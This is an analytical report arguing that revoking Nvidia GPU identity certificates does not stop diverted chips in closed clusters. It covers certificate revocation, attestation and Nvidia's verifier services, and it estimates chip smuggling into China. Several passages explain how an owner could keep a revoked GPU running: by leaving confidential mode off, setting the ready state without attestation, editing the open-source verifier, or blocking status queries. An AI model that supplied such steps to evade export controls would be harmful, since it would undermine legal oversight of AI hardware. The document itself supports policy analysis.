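# Why revoking a chip's identity does not stop diverted AI chips in closed clusters

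## How a chip's identity is revoked and who must act on it

US export controls restrict which countries and companies may receive advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Chips that reach prohibited users anyway are called diverted chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that diverted computing power is hard to track or reclaim. The methods they review for finding out where chips are and who uses them detect violations but do not enforce the rules on their own.

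Some AI chips, including Nvidia's, carry a cryptographic identity that the issuer can revoke. Cancelling a stolen payment card works because the card is useful only when someone presents it, and the shop's terminal checks with the bank before the shop hands over the goods. A diverted chip, by contrast, is useful because it computes, so whether revocation hinders its use depends on who checks its identity and what they do with the result.

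### Certificates, attestation and revocation

A chip's identity rests on a pair of linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A device certificate, signed by the chip's maker, ties that public key to a genuine chip. The usual format is X.509, which websites also use. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008) describes such certificates as having a limited lifetime and a signature that any recipient can check independently, even if the certificate arrived over an untrusted network. The recipient does not need to contact the maker. However, a signature made in the factory stays mathematically valid whatever happens to the chip afterwards.

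Attestation uses the certificate to check a chip's identity and firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. In a common version, the checking party sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware. The checking party confirms that the number matches (so the report is fresh), that the signature fits the public key in the certificate, and that the measurements match known good values. A smuggled chip with genuine firmware passes all these tests, because none of them concerns who owns the chip or where it is. If the issuer wants checking parties to know that a particular chip has been diverted, it has to tell them separately.

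Revocation is one way to tell those who check a chip's certificate that they should no longer trust it. Engineers designed it for more ordinary problems than chip diversion, such as an employee leaving a company or a thief copying a private key. Issuers publish revocations in two main ways.

The older way to revoke a certificate is to put it on a certificate revocation list, a signed and dated list of revoked serial numbers that the issuer publishes. According to Cooper, a system that receives a certificate checks its signature and expiry date, fetches a suitably recent list, and confirms that the serial number is not on it. Issuers publish new lists at regular intervals, such as hourly, daily or weekly, so a revocation may take that long to reach anyone.

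The other way to check is a live query. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) sets the rules for this protocol, usually called OCSP. The checking system sends the certificate's identifier to a status server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". At minimum, "good" means only that no current certificate with that serial number is revoked. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) notes that a revocation list can be days out of date, while OCSP needs the checking application to be online. NVIDIA runs its own OCSP service. A certificate reproduced on an IETF wiki, belonging to the signer of reference values for an NVIDIA network card, gives addresses for both a status server and a revocation list.

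Under either method, whoever receives the certificate must check whether it has been revoked and act on the result. *Atlas* (2026) describes a design for small connected devices in which network gateways and back-end services subscribe to compressed lists of revoked device certificates, look up each device as it tries to connect, and cut off any that are listed. The revoked device itself does nothing differently, and it loses its connection because the gateway or service ends it.

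### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard terms for these parties come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, typically whether to give the attester access to a resource.

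In their examples, a bank's system may decline to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that has shipped an encrypted machine-learning model may withhold the decryption key until the device passes attestation. Refusal has an effect only when the relying party controls something the device's user wants, which here is the transaction or the key.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two models for getting the result to the relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a result from the verifier, then shows it to one relying party after another. The passport model can delay revocation further, since a result issued the day before the chip's certificate was revoked may remain usable until the relying party considers it stale.

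One organization can fill several of these roles. The owner of a data center can act as verifier and relying party for its own chips, and it also writes the policies that both roles apply. It can also do without the maker's certificates. Birkholz and colleagues note that owners often want to vouch for their own devices, either by running their own endorsing service or by loading the devices' keys directly into the verifier's store of trusted keys. An operator who wants attestation for legitimate security reasons, such as catching tampered firmware, can therefore have it without checking the maker's revocation list. The same document makes verifiers and relying parties responsible for checking revocation when they use certificates as the basis of trust, but an architecture document cannot force an unwilling owner to check.

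### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on revocation can now be set out:

1. Revocation changes a record that the issuer publishes. It changes nothing in the chip.
2. The record affects the chip's user only if a relying party consults it and then refuses to deal with the chip.
3. A diverted chip in a closed cluster has no relying party except its owner.
4. The owner has no reason to refuse.

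If all four hold, the cluster goes on computing after the revocation exactly as it did before.

Premise 1 is true by definition, given what Cooper and Santesson and colleagues mean by revocation. Someone could build a chip that fetched the revocation list, found its own serial number there and shut down. But the chip's own hardware or firmware would stop it, and the revocation would only be the trigger. That is on-chip enforcement, which the argument does not cover.

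Premise 2 is also close to a definition, provided "relying party" covers people as well as servers. An inspector who compares serial numbers with a published list is relying on it, and so is a repair shop that turns away a listed chip. If only software counts as a relying party, the premise is false, because a revocation could matter a good deal to a prosecutor even if no computer ever checks it. The wider reading is better, but it means premise 3 must rule out inspectors and repair shops as well as servers.

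Premise 3 is true of closed clusters by definition, because a closed cluster is a group of chips whose operator deals with no outside party that would check revocation. The empirical questions are how many diverted chips sit in such clusters and whether a cluster can stay closed for years as parts fail and software ages. This is the weakest point in the argument, and the one where evidence can most change the argument's strength. A cluster may also be closed in most of its dealings and open in one. If the owner rents capacity to a customer who requires attestation before uploading confidential data, that customer is a relying party, and the owner could lose the contract after revocation while the rest of the machines keep running.

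Premise 4 is a fairly safe claim about motives. Someone who has gone to the trouble of acquiring forbidden chips wants to run them. A revocation for diversion also doesn't indicate that the chip is faulty or compromised, so even a security-minded owner can ignore it without technical risk. The most likely exception is a buyer who learns from the revocation notice that the chips were diverted and acts on it for fear of prosecution.

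### Closed and air-gapped clusters

A cluster can be closed even while connected to the internet, if nobody it deals with checks its chips' device certificates. An air-gapped cluster, which is physically cut off from outside networks, can be closed, but so can one whose operator downloads openly published model weights, collects training text from websites and sells a chatbot to customers online. None of these activities ordinarily requires a chip's device certificate. A browser does receive a certificate when it opens a secure web page, but that certificate identifies the website, not the processors behind it.

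A willing operator can check for revoked chips even in an air-gapped cluster. Cooper's rules allow any means of distributing revocation lists, so a technician could carry the latest list into the building on a disk. An OCSP query would not work there because it needs a live connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a fuller arrangement, in which owners of air-gapped chips collect the device identifiers, send them to a regulator and receive operating licenses in return. The regulator can then decide whether the chips may run without a network link to the cluster.

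An air gap is poor evidence of wrongdoing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), many developers of the most advanced AI are looking to air-gapping and similar measures to improve their security. A rule that treated every offline cluster as diverted would catch some of the most careful legitimate operators and miss diverted clusters that stay online.

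### What happens when no answer comes

A default-allow chip works until something stops it, while a default-deny chip stops unless something permits it to continue. Revocation suits a default-deny setting, where a bad or missing answer means no access. The relying party in RFC 9334 follows this rule, assuming that the attester does not comply and granting access only on a satisfactory result. This protects the relying party's own resources but does not stop the chip from running. A default-allow chip that every relying party refuses can still multiply matrices for its owner.

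Some designs build the default into the device itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that forces a reboot if it stops receiving fresh attestation results, as a defense against malware that holds machines hostage. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a stronger design for data-center AI chips, in which a security module would block the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current operating license.

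Any party that checks a certificate's status and gets no reply faces the same choice. It can refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it anyway (soft-fail). Santesson and colleagues chose hard-fail in the OCSP rules, under which a client suspends acceptance until the answer arrives. Web browsers chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google Chrome engineer, explained why in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Status servers are sometimes unreachable for innocent reasons. For example, hotel networks often require users to log in on a secure page while blocking everything else, including status servers. And if every browser insisted on an answer, anyone who knocked a status server offline would also make many websites unreachable.

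So browsers accepted a certificate when the status check got no answer, a policy known as soft-fail, and the check lost most of its value against attackers. Someone able to impersonate a website usually controls the victim's connection and can also block the status query. In an earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checking to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds, and they told the certificate issuer which sites a person was visiting. Chrome dropped most online checks and began sending its users a short list of important revocations. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes soft-fail as the practice of most browsers that use OCSP.

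Firefox now has a better method that needs no live query. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how the browser keeps on the user's computer a compressed record of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs and refreshes it every 12 hours. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's list covers about 1% of revocations. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, has shut down its OCSP service, which handled some 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, announced that Let's Encrypt would publish revocations only as lists, mainly to protect privacy.

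Firefox's solution does not carry over to chips in closed clusters. Firefox users want to know about bad certificates, and the problem was getting that information to them despite slow servers and hostile networks. The owner of a closed cluster already knows where the chips came from and does not want anyone to act on a revocation. Nobody there sends a query to check whether a chip has been revoked, so a faster or more complete list would change nothing.

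The web's experience applies more directly to chips that would check their own status. Langley allowed that soft-fail checking, which lets an operation proceed when the server doesn't respond, still helps in some settings. One is verifying a signed program that arrived by email, because an attacker who can send an email often cannot interfere with the recipient's network. The owner of a cluster, however, controls every cable that leads to the chips and could defeat soft-fail checking with a firewall rule. To constrain such an owner, a chip would have to stop working when it received no response, so any lost connection at a lawful data center could cause a shutdown. Langley's preferred remedy for the web was certificates that last only days, so that a bad one soon expires unless someone renews it. The equivalent for chips is an operating license that expires.

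## What a revoked GPU loses under Nvidia's attestation service

NVIDIA already runs the services that revocation needs. It operates the OCSP service and supplies software that checks the certificates of its recent data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) and acts on the results.

Attestation is mainly used for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and models from the company running the machine. Normally, a server's administrator can read the memory of the programs on it. In confidential mode, the customer works in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the computer whose memory the main processor encrypts, and the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its own memory. Because this protection depends on the hardware, attestation gives the customer evidence that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware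 and has the mode switched on.

### From the key to the result token

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how the H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, operates in confidential mode. Much of the design is proprietary, so they combined patents, talks and forum posts with experiments on the one open-source component, the GPU's kernel driver. Their account and NVIDIA's own documents give these steps:

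1. The verifier, here a program inside the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU. One belongs to the identity key that NVIDIA burned into the silicon, and the other to an attestation key that the GPU derives as it starts up and uses to sign reports. The driver supplies the remaining three, which connect the GPU's identity to NVIDIA's root certificate.
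2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot vouch for a fake GPU. It checks the signatures along the chain and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service about the status of the certificates. A revocation of the GPU shows up here.
3. If the chain passes, the verifier requests a signed report and sends a fresh random number for the GPU to include in it. The report has 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some piece of firmware or configuration.
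4. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads the matching reference measurements, which are signed lists of the hashes a sound GPU should produce, from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. These lists have certificates of their own, and the verifier checks them for revocation too.
5. The verifier compares the hashes in the report with the reference measurements. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
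6. The verifier reports the result, and the user can choose to make the GPU available for work.

To target a single diverted GPU, NVIDIA would revoke that GPU's device identity certificate. The certificates above it in the chain are also used to authenticate other GPUs, so revoking one of those would affect lawful owners too.

The result usually takes the form of a token, a signed file that the relying party's software can read. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists its fields. In version 3.0 of the format, a group called `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` covers the GPU's own certificates, and four of its fields matter here:

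- `x-nvidia-cert-status` is "valid", "expired", "invalid" or "revoked".
- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` gives the OCSP service's answer.
- `x-nvidia-cert-revocation-reason` gives the reason for a revocation.
- `x-nvidia-cert-expiration-date` gives the date on which the certificate runs out.

A separate field, `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`, contains a message if the revocation reason is `CERT_HOLD`, a suspension that the issuer can later lift. The `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` field gives the overall verdict as true or false. Version 2.0 combined revocation with expiry and several other checks in a single true-or-false field, so a relying party could not tell from a value of false whether NVIDIA had revoked the GPU.

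The token has similar groups for the certificates behind the driver and firmware measurements. The remedy depends on which certificate is revoked. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, which covers its Python tools, a user with a revoked driver or firmware version must switch to an unrevoked one. If the revoked certificate is in the GPU's own chain, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Its cloud verifier returns error 5002, `CERTIFICATE_STATUS_REVOKED`, with an empty set of results. Both the error and the recommendation go to the user, and the guide describes no command that then shuts the GPU down.

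### Whether a GPU checks its own status before running work

In confidential mode, a GPU that passes attestation must still be switched to what NVIDIA calls the ready state before it can run programs. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* tie this state to whether the GPU accepts requests from client programs. If attestation itself switched the GPU to the ready state, a revoked GPU would stay idle in confidential mode whatever its owner wanted.

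Revoking a GPU's identity does not by itself keep the GPU idle. According to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software, a GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. The user, or the software managing the machines, has to set the ready state with the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`, which includes no attestation report or result token. Google Cloud tells customers who rent confidential machines to run the same command after each reboot. A careful operator will write a script that runs the command only after a successful check, in which case revocation does keep the GPU idle, but the operator can change that script.

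NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that if a GPU's ready state returns to zero after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only way to recover is to reset the whole virtual machine. Whoever administers the virtual machine therefore controls whether the GPU is withheld from confidential work.

NVIDIA requires the ready state only when confidential computing is on. Operators can still attest an ordinary GPU, but they have to install the attestation software separately and start the check themselves. NVIDIA's documents describe no point at which an ordinary GPU or its driver checks the certificate's status before running work.

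When a GPU starts, its security processor checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. This check needs no network connection and does not involve the GPU's device certificate. Gu and colleagues point out that it also cannot detect whether NVIDIA has since revoked the firmware. A diverted GPU with genuine firmware therefore passes the check even after revocation.

Documentation can't rule out a hidden revocation check, particularly when so much of the firmware is closed. But the owner could block a check that lets the GPU keep running when it gets no response. A check that shuts the GPU down without a response would have disabled every GPU in every air-gapped data center, and lawful operators would have noticed.

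The owner also decides whether confidential mode is on. Gu and colleagues assume that anyone who controls the host machine can change this setting, with the change taking effect when the GPU next resets. Their threat model treats that person as a possible attacker because confidential computing protects a tenant from the machine's owner. In a closed cluster, the owner and the tenant are usually the same organization, so this protection matters much less.

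### Three places to run the verifier

NVIDIA offers three ways to check a GPU, which differ mainly in how much of the checking happens on the customer's premises. The ratings in the last two rows come from NVIDIA's *Integration Options*.

| | Cloud service | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA | The customer | The customer |
| Source of revocation status | NVIDIA's OCSP service | NVIDIA's OCSP service | Saved OCSP answers |
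| Dependence on the network | High | Medium | Low |
| Local control | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |

The cloud service, called the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, takes the GPU's evidence and returns the token. Other companies build on it. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, can check a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs together, and by default it forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Intel (2026) warns that if NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets an error and no token. This is the hard-fail rule that web browsers declined to adopt. It suits a customer who is about to upload secrets, because waiting does less harm than sending them to a GPU of unknown status.

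The local verifier compares measurements on the customer's own machine, but it depends on NVIDIA for revocation data. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's reference-measurement and OCSP services among the components. Intel's version of the local verifier has the same dependence.

One user who was new to confidential computing ran into this difference after setting up an H200, another Hopper GPU, with an Intel processor on an air-gapped network. The user followed NVIDIA's deployment guide and chose the local verifier, but attestation failed because the OCSP request timed out. The user then realized that the local verifier still needed both online services, and asked whether there was any way to attest a GPU offline.

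Attestation failed because the verifier could not check whether the H200's certificates were still valid. The user reported no fault in the H200 itself, and nothing in the account suggests that NVIDIA had revoked it. The timeout occurred in a program on the CPU that was waiting for a reply from the internet. An operator who required a successful check before setting the ready state would have had an idle GPU, but only because of that policy. With confidential mode off, the same H200 would not have needed the query.

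The case is only one user's account, but it fits NVIDIA's description of the software. It shows that a strict status check can cause problems for a user who wants to follow the rules but cannot get an answer, while the owner of a diverted GPU can skip the check.

NVIDIA's advice on offline use is somewhat inconsistent. Its *Deployment Guide* recommends local attestation for air-gapped systems, although the local verifier's standard workflow uses two online services. Trust Outpost, which a customer runs on its own premises, fits the need better. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it keeps copies of the reference measurements and OCSP data and suits air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

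NVIDIA can also decline to supply Trust Outpost to a customer it suspects of holding diverted GPUs, which gives it modest leverage. The customer would lose a convenient way to check its GPUs, but the GPUs would keep running.

NVIDIA also announced that its cloud verifier, OCSP service and reference-measurement service would require an API key, a credential linked to a customer account, from August 15, 2025. The deployment guide still describes this as a future requirement. Once keys are required, NVIDIA could refuse to serve an account and could see which account was asking about which certificate, because every OCSP query identifies the certificate. That could help an investigator if a diverted GPU's owner used the service, but it also gives the owner another reason to avoid the service.

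### How long a revocation takes to reach the verifier

Verifiers can save NVIDIA's answers about certificates and reuse them, because querying NVIDIA about every certificate at every check would be slow, and impossible on an air-gapped site. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate after a verifier has saved a "good" answer for it, the verifier can keep treating the certificate as good until it discards that answer.

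NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* gives the rule for its current software. The operator sets a time limit for saved answers, and each answer also states when the next update is due. The software keeps the answer until whichever comes first. In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, which concerns a certificate for reference measurements, the next update is due exactly 24 hours after the answer. If answers about GPU certificates last equally long, a revocation can take up to a day to get past the saved copy:

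*longest delay from saved answers = the shorter of (operator's time limit, 24 hours)*

Suppose the verifier saves a "good" answer at 6:00 a.m. and NVIDIA revokes the GPU at 6:05. If the verifier's time limit for saved answers is one hour, it keeps passing the GPU until 7:00. If the limit is a week, it keeps passing the GPU until 6:00 the next morning, when the answer itself expires.

A relying party can shorten this delay by requiring a live answer. As in attestation, the query includes a random number and the signed reply repeats it, which shows that the reply is fresh. The token records whether the two numbers matched. NVIDIA's local verifier has an option to leave the random number out, so a customer who relies on someone else's verifier has reason to check that field in the token.

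A verifier detects a revocation only when it runs a check, which adds to the delay from saved answers. If a customer attests a GPU only once, at the start of a two-week training run, and NVIDIA revokes the GPU on the second day, the run can finish without interruption. A customer who wants to know sooner has to attest again during the run and decide in advance what to do if the check fails.

On an air-gapped site, someone has to bring the new answers in. If Trust Outpost applied the 24-hour limit strictly, the site would need a delivery every day. A longer limit would make the site easier to run but would also let a revoked GPU pass for longer. This is an ordinary trade-off for a lawful operator, but the limit has no effect on an owner who runs no verifier.

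### Whether a GPU's certificate expires

Intel publishes an example token for two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in which each GPU's NVIDIA certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. The X.509 standard uses this date for certificates with no set end date, unlike the short-lived certificates that Langley preferred for the web. An H200's certificate may carry a different date, but the Blackwell example gives no sign that NVIDIA uses expiry to make owners return for new certificates.

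Other certificates in the same system do expire. In Intel's example, the certificates for the firmware and driver measurements expire in October and December 2027. An operator who attests GPUs after those dates will need new reference measurements with new certificates, which NVIDIA can issue.

If a certificate expires without a replacement, NVIDIA's cloud verifier reports error 4011 and gives the token the status "expired". Operators who set the ready state only after a successful check could not then use their GPUs for confidential work until they obtained new data or relaxed the rule. Ordinary work would continue because it requires no attestation.

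Even if NVIDIA gave every GPU a certificate that lasted a week, the owner of a closed cluster could let it lapse, because an expired certificate, like a revoked one, has no effect unless a relying party checks it. To put pressure on such an owner, the GPU itself would have to stop working when its certificate expired, and NVIDIA's documents describe no such mechanism.

### One revoked H200 in three settings

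Suppose an H200 reaches a buyer its export terms forbid. NVIDIA finds out and revokes the GPU's device identity certificate. The GPU has genuine firmware and sound hardware.

**(a) The owner rents the H200 to a customer who demands attestation.** The customer starts a confidential virtual machine and runs the verifier before uploading its data and model. Once any cached response has expired, the OCSP service returns "revoked" and the check fails. The customer then uploads nothing, and the owner loses the rental income.

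Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in a request and gives one overall result for all of them, so a customer who checks only that result could reject a whole server because of one revoked H200. But the token also includes a result for each GPU, so the owner can identify the revoked H200, replace it with an unrevoked GPU, and move it to in-house work or to a customer who doesn't ask for attestation. The owner then has the trouble of swapping the H200 and can't use it for customers who require attestation, but it still computes as fast as before.

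**(b) The H200 is in a private cluster whose owner runs the verifier and sets its policy.** The owner might want confidential mode to protect a model from the cluster's technicians. The verifier finds the revocation, and if the owner's software requires the check to pass, confidential work on the H200 stops.

The owner can get a revoked GPU running again. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line verifier lists options for supplying a custom policy file, continuing when a certificate is only on hold, and choosing the address of the OCSP server. Changing the address would not by itself make a revoked certificate appear good, since the software also checks that a trusted server signed the answer. But NVIDIA publishes the attestation software as open source, so the owner can remove the revocation test and keep the tests that matter for security, such as whether the firmware measurements match.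 The owner can also set the GPU's ready state without running the verifier.

In a closed cluster, the owner of a revoked GPU loses some engineering time and NVIDIA's current endorsement, which matters only if someone else wants to see it. The owner can still detect tampered firmware as long as they have reference measurements for the installed versions.

A model developer might check whether a GPU has been revoked before letting it run the developer's model. NVIDIA has a reference design for the arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues mention, in which a key server releases the key to an encrypted model only after the machines pass attestation. If whoever controls the key checks revocation, a revoked H200 cannot run that model, even in the owner's own building. The owner would have to use another model, such as one with openly published weights or one trained in-house. Revocation therefore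 affects some private clusters, but only those whose owners still need something from outside, such as a model's key.

**(c) The H200 is in a private cluster with confidential mode off.** No verifier runs, nobody sets a ready state, and no program queries the OCSP service, so a training run in progress when NVIDIA revokes the H200 continues. Revocation doesn't affect the owner's current use of the GPU, but it rules out some later options, such as renting the H200 to the customer in setting (a) or obtaining the encrypted model in setting (b).

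An owner gives up little by leaving confidential mode off and may gain something. As of late 2025, NVIDIA listed several features that did not work in confidential mode. One was GPUDirect RDMA, which operators use to speed up training across many servers by letting network cards move data straight to and from GPU memory. Another was a feature for dividing one GPU among several jobs. The owner of a large training cluster therefore had technical reasons to leave the mode off, even if its GPUs had valid certificates.

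## Who runs diverted Nvidia chips in China

How much revocation matters depends on where diverted chips end up, and nobody has surveyed their owners. The evidence comes from court cases, procurement notices, trade data, news reports and, since November 2026, traces that chips left in published AI models. This evidence shows fairly well how chips reach China, but less well who ends up with them. None of it shows directly whether anyone checks the chips' certificates, so the best way to judge is by what each user does with the chips and whom the user deals with.

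*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes two main ways Chinese companies get restricted chips. Smugglers bring the chips into China, or companies install them in Southeast Asian data centers and rent out remote access. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, and the US moved to restrict it only in November 2026. The rented chips are also in buildings that outsiders can visit. The estimates below cover only chips smuggled into China.

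### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 GPU, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

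The estimate combines a count of chips leaving the lawful supply chain with a count of chips sold or handed over in China. The two counts should roughly agree because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

To estimate departures, Epoch AI compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or just under 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected schemes. The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI centrally assumes that 25% of diversion is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If the known cases added up to 100,000 chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

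To estimate sales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Newspaper investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 vendors. The number of chips each sells is much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 per vendor in a normal year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports outside this market.

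The estimate based on departures had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on sales had a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the departures estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate's median was still closer to the sales figure because Epoch AI averaged two distributions with long upper tails.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of allegations. One is a US prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro, and the other is the suspected diversion of chips by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which denies it. Epoch AI's model allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China.

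Tavenner (2026) quotes another figure, over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. This is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips for those two years. Epoch AI's headline number of 660,000 measures computing power rather than the number of chips. The table compares Epoch AI's medians with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

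| Estimate | Years covered | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because the analysts assumed different mixes of chip models. An A100, from the generation before Hopper, counts as about a third of an H100, while a Blackwell B200 counts as more than two. CNAS assumed more A100s in 2024 than Epoch AI did, and ChinaTalk assumed fewer Blackwells in 2025. All the ranges are wide, and Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 211,000 to 1.09 million chips.

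Reports from later in 2026 suggest a number in the upper half of that range, though on weaker evidence. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be half of Epoch AI's median count. That number comes from two people who know the executive, and it may overlap with cases already on the list. Grunewald also estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

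### What US prosecutions show

Prosecutions give firmer numbers for individual schemes. Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) covers three of the four main cases. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers the fourth, against a company called Hao Global. The value of the smallest case comes from OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, and two of the chip counts come from Epoch AI.

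| Case | Alleged value | Hardware | What reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | Servers with about 80,000 GPUs | At least $510 million worth, according to the indictment |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million | 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips | Nothing, because the order failed |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | H100s and H200s | About 1,776 GPUs, according to a plea deal |
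| Janford Realtor | About $3.9 million | A100s, H200s and supercomputers with H100s | 400 A100s |

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse a Supermicro co-founder and two other people of sending servers from the United States through Taiwan to another company, whose role was to repackage them for China, according to CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The indictment describes the intermediary as unable to store or use so many servers. Grunewald writes that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

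The Hao Global case shows how easily chips can be diverted. In October 2024, the company paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each. It told Lenovo that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen that the court documents do not name. The Wire China traced the shipment from a warehouse in North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong.

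That gap is typical because prosecutors charge the people they can reach, who are mostly sellers and middlemen. Court files therefore describe the route in detail but often leave out the cluster where the chips end up. The files could still help someone who wanted to revoke the chips. Manufacturers normally record the serial numbers of the servers they ship, and investigators who obtain those records could list the GPUs in a diverted shipment. But Gerut quotes a defense lawyer who says most investigations take years, by which time the chips may have done much of their useful work.

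### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to establish that chips are missing. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 NVIDIA audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that NVIDIA said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. NVIDIA later said that it had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips by visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there.

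Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to connect the company with past investment by the Chinese state. That connection is relevant to whether Megaspeed could lawfully own the chips and rent them out, but it does not show where the 50,000 chips were.

An audit of this kind could in principle produce a list of chips to revoke. If NVIDIA knew the serial numbers of all the chips it had sold to Megaspeed and of those it had found, it could identify the missing ones. But if it had revoked all 50,000 chips it had not found in its first search, Megaspeed would still have had nearly all of them, according to NVIDIA's later account. Revocation would also have affected these chips more than the diverted ones, because someone is more likely to check a chip's identity when it is rented to outside customers.

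### What public records catch

C4ADS, a nonprofit in Washington that investigates illicit trade, looked for diverted chips in documents that anyone can obtain. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, and described three pathways by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Universities and research institutes buy them directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million.
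- Traders ship them through other countries. The trade data contained 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership import them. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The purchases and shipments total about $15 million, well under 1% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the volume, since they include only chips that a document explicitly mentions. Buyers also bury GPUs in large orders for many products. Public records therefore seem to show small purchases by institutions that have to publish their contracts, but not those by private companies that buy thousands of chips at a time.

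C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes some of the buyers. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. Minzu University, which serves ethnic minorities, ordered a facial recognition server for "smart classrooms".

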